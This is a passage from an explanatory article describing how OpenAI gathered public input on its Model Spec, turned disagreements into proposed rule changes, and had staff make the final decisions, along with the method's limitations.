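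The company turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model searched for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher picked up subtler points, such as how people wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but couldn't have read the responses from a much larger group.

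The public's input was advisory, and OpenAI's staff then made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected some on grounds of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the update changed the guidelines on generating political content. The reviewers also weighed risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at individuals. This is a sensible reason for a review, since someone ranking a single answer has no reason to think about a million similar ones.

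Participants never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI can't be sure that it understood their views correctly. Earlier pilot studies, which OpenAI described in February 2025, asked around 1,000 people to review proposed rules as well as model behaviour. Having the same people review both would let those who raised an objection say whether the new wording addresses it.

The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether anyone's views had changed, and OpenAI acknowledges that its methods don't yet capture how principles shift over time. But the company has published the data, so another team could give the same prompts and answers to a similar group in 2030, ask them for their reasons, and show them the 2025 results before asking whether the rule should change.
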